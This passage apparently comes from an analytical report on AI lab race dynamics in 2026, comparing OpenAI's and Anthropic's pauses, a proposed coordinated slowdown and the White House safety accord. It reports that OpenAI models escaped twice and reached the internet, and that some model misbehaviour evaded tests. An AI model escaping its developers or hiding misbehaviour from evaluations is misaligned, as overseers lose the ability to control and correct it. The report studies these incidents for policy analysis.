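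The model fits some of what labs did. Anthropic's revised policy makes a delay depend partly on being in the lead, and in the model the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days were short enough for a lab with a small lead. But a lab that cared only about winning would have had less reason to pause by itself, as OpenAI did twice. In August, OpenAI's closest rival said it saw no need to follow.

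Slowing down together is attractive because the teams' order in the model doesn't change if they all add the same amount of safety. By 11 September Altman had told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The chief executives who then endorsed Amodei's proposal agreed to the idea of a shared slowdown, but still had to negotiate its rate, starting date and how to check it. Without checks, each lab could gain by secretly adding less safety than it promised.

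OpenAI's September pause began soon after those endorsements, but an escape caused it. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait before using new models for research are better evidence that the idea had some effect, although Anthropic adopted both voluntarily. METR's estimate can't show whether the agreement slowed anyone down, because it measures progress over a whole year.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. It is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

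These dates concern how companies check themselves, and none sets a maximum pace. Days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. In the model's terms, the accord might help American companies trust one another, but it does little to reduce enmity between countries. Auditors could still make a later agreement on pace easier to check.

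The result about information also complicates OpenAI's decision to publish how its models' perplexity had changed over time. A shared measure of capability would help labs agree on limits, but it would also show each lab how close its rivals were. In the model, that knowledge makes a race more dangerous if no agreement follows. The result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it isn't an argument against publishing information about safeguards.

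### Did limits or incidents cause the slowdowns?

| Slowdown in 2026 | Main trigger | Written limit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops staff from using a model for long tasks | Misbehaviour that tests had missed | Absent | Not stated |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face attack | Absent | Two weeks |
| OpenAI delays parts of Astra's development and release | Tests for a threshold set in advance | Kept | About three and a half weeks |
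| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | A second escape | Absent | 11 days |
| Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run | Its own wish to improve security and alignment | Absent | At least six weeks |

Only the Astra delay clearly followed from a limit the lab had written beforehand. But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down, so the threshold might not have had the same effect a month earlier.

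The tally may understate the effect of limits. When a limit leads a lab to build its safeguards early, as Google DeepMind's alert did, there may be no pause to report, whereas an incident usually causes a visible stop. Limits also gave OpenAI something definite to test Astra against, while it had to invent a response to each escape.

But waiting for incidents works only if people can survive the first ones. The July attack and the September escape did limited damage and gave OpenAI time to change its rules. In both cases, its models reached the internet before the company stopped them.
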